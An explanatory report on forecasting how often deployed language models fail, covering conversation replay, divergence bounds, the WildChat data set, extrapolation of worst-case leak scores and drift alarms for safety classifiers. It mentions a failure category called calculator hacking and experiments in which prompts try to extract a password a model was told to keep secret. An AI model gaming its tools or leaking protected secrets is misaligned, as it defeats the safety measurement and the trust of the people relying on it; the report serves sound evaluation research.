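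The largest errors came from the second factor, the surroundings. Had these been reproduced perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changed conversations can therefore account for a factor of at most about 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the surroundings must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that served users, which they have since fixed. Tool use is harder to reproduce because the results depend on files and services outside the conversation. One factor can also raise a forecast while the other lowers it, so a forecast may be accurate only because the two errors cancel.

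A divergence over entire conversations, including replies and tool results, would reflect differences between the replay environment and the real one. But before release, the new model has no real replies to compare with the replayed ones.

The forecasts for the changed conversations were much more accurate than a KL bound could have guaranteed. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replayed replies. The KL divergence would have to be below 0.00008 nats to guarantee that changed prompts raise this rate by a factor of no more than 2.5. At 0.01 nats, about a twentieth of the value for the three-prompt example, the bound would allow a 38-fold rise. Real traffic apparently did not shift towards the failures in the way the worst case requires. This evidence comes from one product over eight months, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of robustness to sudden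 changes in what a model can do, such as new tools.

Traffic also changed during a single model's deployment. In the median category, failure rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but the variation still suggests that forecasters should use the most recent conversations available rather than sample from a longer period, as the study did.

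### Recent traffic and an older public data set

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their transcripts. For each new model, the team replayed 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

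In a later comparison on its alignment blog, OpenAI found that 95% of predictions based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. The errors were 1.86 times as large as those from replaying a model's own deployment data.

More similar traffic thus gave better forecasts, but forecasts from data two years out of date were only modestly worse. Two data sets are too few to show how fast the error grows with the divergence, and nobody has estimated the divergence for either. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies', because its conversations came from ChatGPT.

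### Forecasts under a deliberate shift

Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately created a shift and measured how much it worsened forecasts of a model's worst failure. They used a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. It scores each test prompt by how close the model comes to failing, fits a line to the highest scores, and extends the line to predict the highest score among many more prompts.

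In one experiment, a small language model had instructions never to reveal a password. The test set had 44 prompts that tried to extract it, and the deployment set had about 890. When both sets came from the same mixture of prompts, the mean squared error in the base-10 logarithm of the leak probability was 3.08, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 57. When the test set contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set only other families, the mean squared error rose to 13.83, or a factor of more than 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

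Examples of the same shift with other passwords made the forecasts much more accurate. A linear correction, fitted to earlier forecasts and their outcomes, cut the squared error by a factor of about 12, to 1.18. Retraining the model to make its failures easier to forecast cut it by a factor of about 5, to 0.455. Both remedies needed samples from deployment, and neither used a divergence. Schwarzer and Niekum note that they did not test an unanticipated shift.

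They also prove that a small KL divergence cannot prevent errors of this kind. Suppose risk scores in testing have an exponential tail, a million prompts arrive in deployment, and deployment differs from testing only in that 2 prompts in a million are much riskier. One deployment prompt in a million can then exceed a score that only 1 in 148 million test prompts would reach, even though the KL divergence is at most 0.000017 nats. A limit on the ratio of tail probabilities does help. If high scores are at most ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the forecaster can extend the line to ten million prompts instead of one million.

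### Choosing a model on the wrong data

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured the excess harm from choosing whichever model looks safest on data that differ from deployment. Excess harm is the chosen model's harm rate on new requests minus that of the model that was safest on them. On HELM Safety, a benchmark with results for 44 models, they first split the requests at random into one set for choosing a model and another for scoring it. The excess harm was 0.3 percentage points with two models to choose from and 3.0 with all 44. When the scoring set contained only categories of request missing from the choosing set, the excess harm rose to 4.5 and 11.3 points, respectively.

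AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, showed a seven- to ninefold increase, from 0.3–0.4 points to 2.7–2.8. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. Of seven safety data sets that Bhatti and Vaddina selected by rules fixed in advance, only three passed their planned statistical test for an increase, and on two the figure was slightly lower under the shift. In some data sets, several models gave no harmful replies, so a bad choice was unlikely. The size of the effect also depended on the judge, since the 11.3 points come from counting a reply as harmful if either of two judges did, and one of the judges alone gave 1.2.

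These experiments are an extreme case because the two sets of requests have no category in common. Every Rényi divergence between them is therefore infinite on every data set, including those where the shift was harmless, and the bounds would allow any failure rate up to 100%. The harm from the shift depended on whether the models' safety ranking carried over to new categories, which the divergence does not measure.

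### Scoring deployment conversations directly

Estimating D(P||Q) requires a sample from P, and a developer who has one could score the model on it instead. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent deployment conversations without a failure are enough to show that P(A) is below 1 in 1,000. For the same guarantee, the KL bound would need 30,000 test prompts without a failure and an upper limit on the divergence, which samples alone cannot establish. Scoring conversations from after the release also captures the model's real surroundings, which caused the largest errors in the replay study.

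*How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) includes deployment simulation among the company's current methods. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between how agents behave in safety tests and in production.

Estimating a divergence takes only unscored prompts, which saves money on scoring if the test scores already exist or test cases are much cheaper to judge than real ones. For example, a test prompt may come with a known right answer, whereas an expert might have to read a real conversation about chemistry to decide whether the reply gave dangerous help. Otherwise the saving is small, because forecasting with KL also needs thousands of scored replies, from Q instead of P. One divergence estimate can be reused for many models, but so can one sample of conversations for replay, so reuse does not clearly favour divergences.

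Traffic also changes, so a direct score describes only the period the sample came from. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal habits among the possible causes. Unlike a direct score, a tolerated divergence specifies how far traffic can move before the result no longer holds, but it cannot predict whether traffic will move that far. A developer could measure how much past months differed from one another and assume that the next will differ by no more, but the launch of a new tool could suddenly make that assumption false.

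### Divergence as a drift alarm

A divergence may be more useful for deciding when to test again. This only requires detecting that P and Q have become less similar, so a lower bound on the divergence is enough, and one can be estimated from samples even with coarse topic labels.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm of this type on classifiers that screen requests for harmful content. Leong points out that correct labels for such requests seldom arrive in real time, so a scheduled accuracy check may find a problem only after days or weeks. The alarm instead compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). Like KL and Rényi divergences, this statistic measures how much two distributions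 differ, but it is calculated differently.

The alarm detected 86.8% of the artificial shifts without going off on matching streams that had no shift. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 requests on average to detect a shift. These were fairly easy cases, because the shifted requests were mostly harmful and the reference requests were benign. Leong also stresses that the experiment tested whether the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss in accuracy. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless the operator recalibrated the threshold on representative requests.

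Leong also tried to correct for the shift by weighting old requests by estimated density ratios, but this mostly failed. The estimates came from a simple model trained to separate old requests from new ones in the classifiers' embeddings. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated the two sets perfectly, which pushed every weight to the lowest value the software allowed. All the old requests then counted equally, as if there had been no correction, and nothing signalled the failure. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped on the one type of shift Leong retested.

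These alarms respond to changes in a sizeable share of traffic. If a dangerous kind of request rises from almost zero to 1 in 1,000 requests, about 90% of windows of 100 requests will still contain no such request. An alarm is therefore a good reason to score fresh conversations, but the absence of an alarm is little evidence about rare failures.

### One failure in ten million conversations

Direct sampling also becomes inadequate when failures are very rare. If none of the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations had contained a particular catastrophic failure, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about 1 in 230,000. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have more than 40 such failures daily. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million conversations without a failure.

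The grader's false positives also become a problem at this scale. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 100,000, it will produce about 300 false alarms in 30 million conversations. At a true failure rate of 1 in 10 million, those conversations would contain about three real failures, and people would have to read every flagged case to find them.

A KL bound cannot fill the gap, because the divergence it allows shrinks with the failure rate. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the imbalance. This works only if the developer can identify those conversations, and Williams and colleagues add that it would still miss failures that arise from new abilities and that old conversations do not elicit. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous. Extrapolating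 a line from milder results avoids this danger, but it has underestimated risk. Schwarzer and Niekum used it on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.
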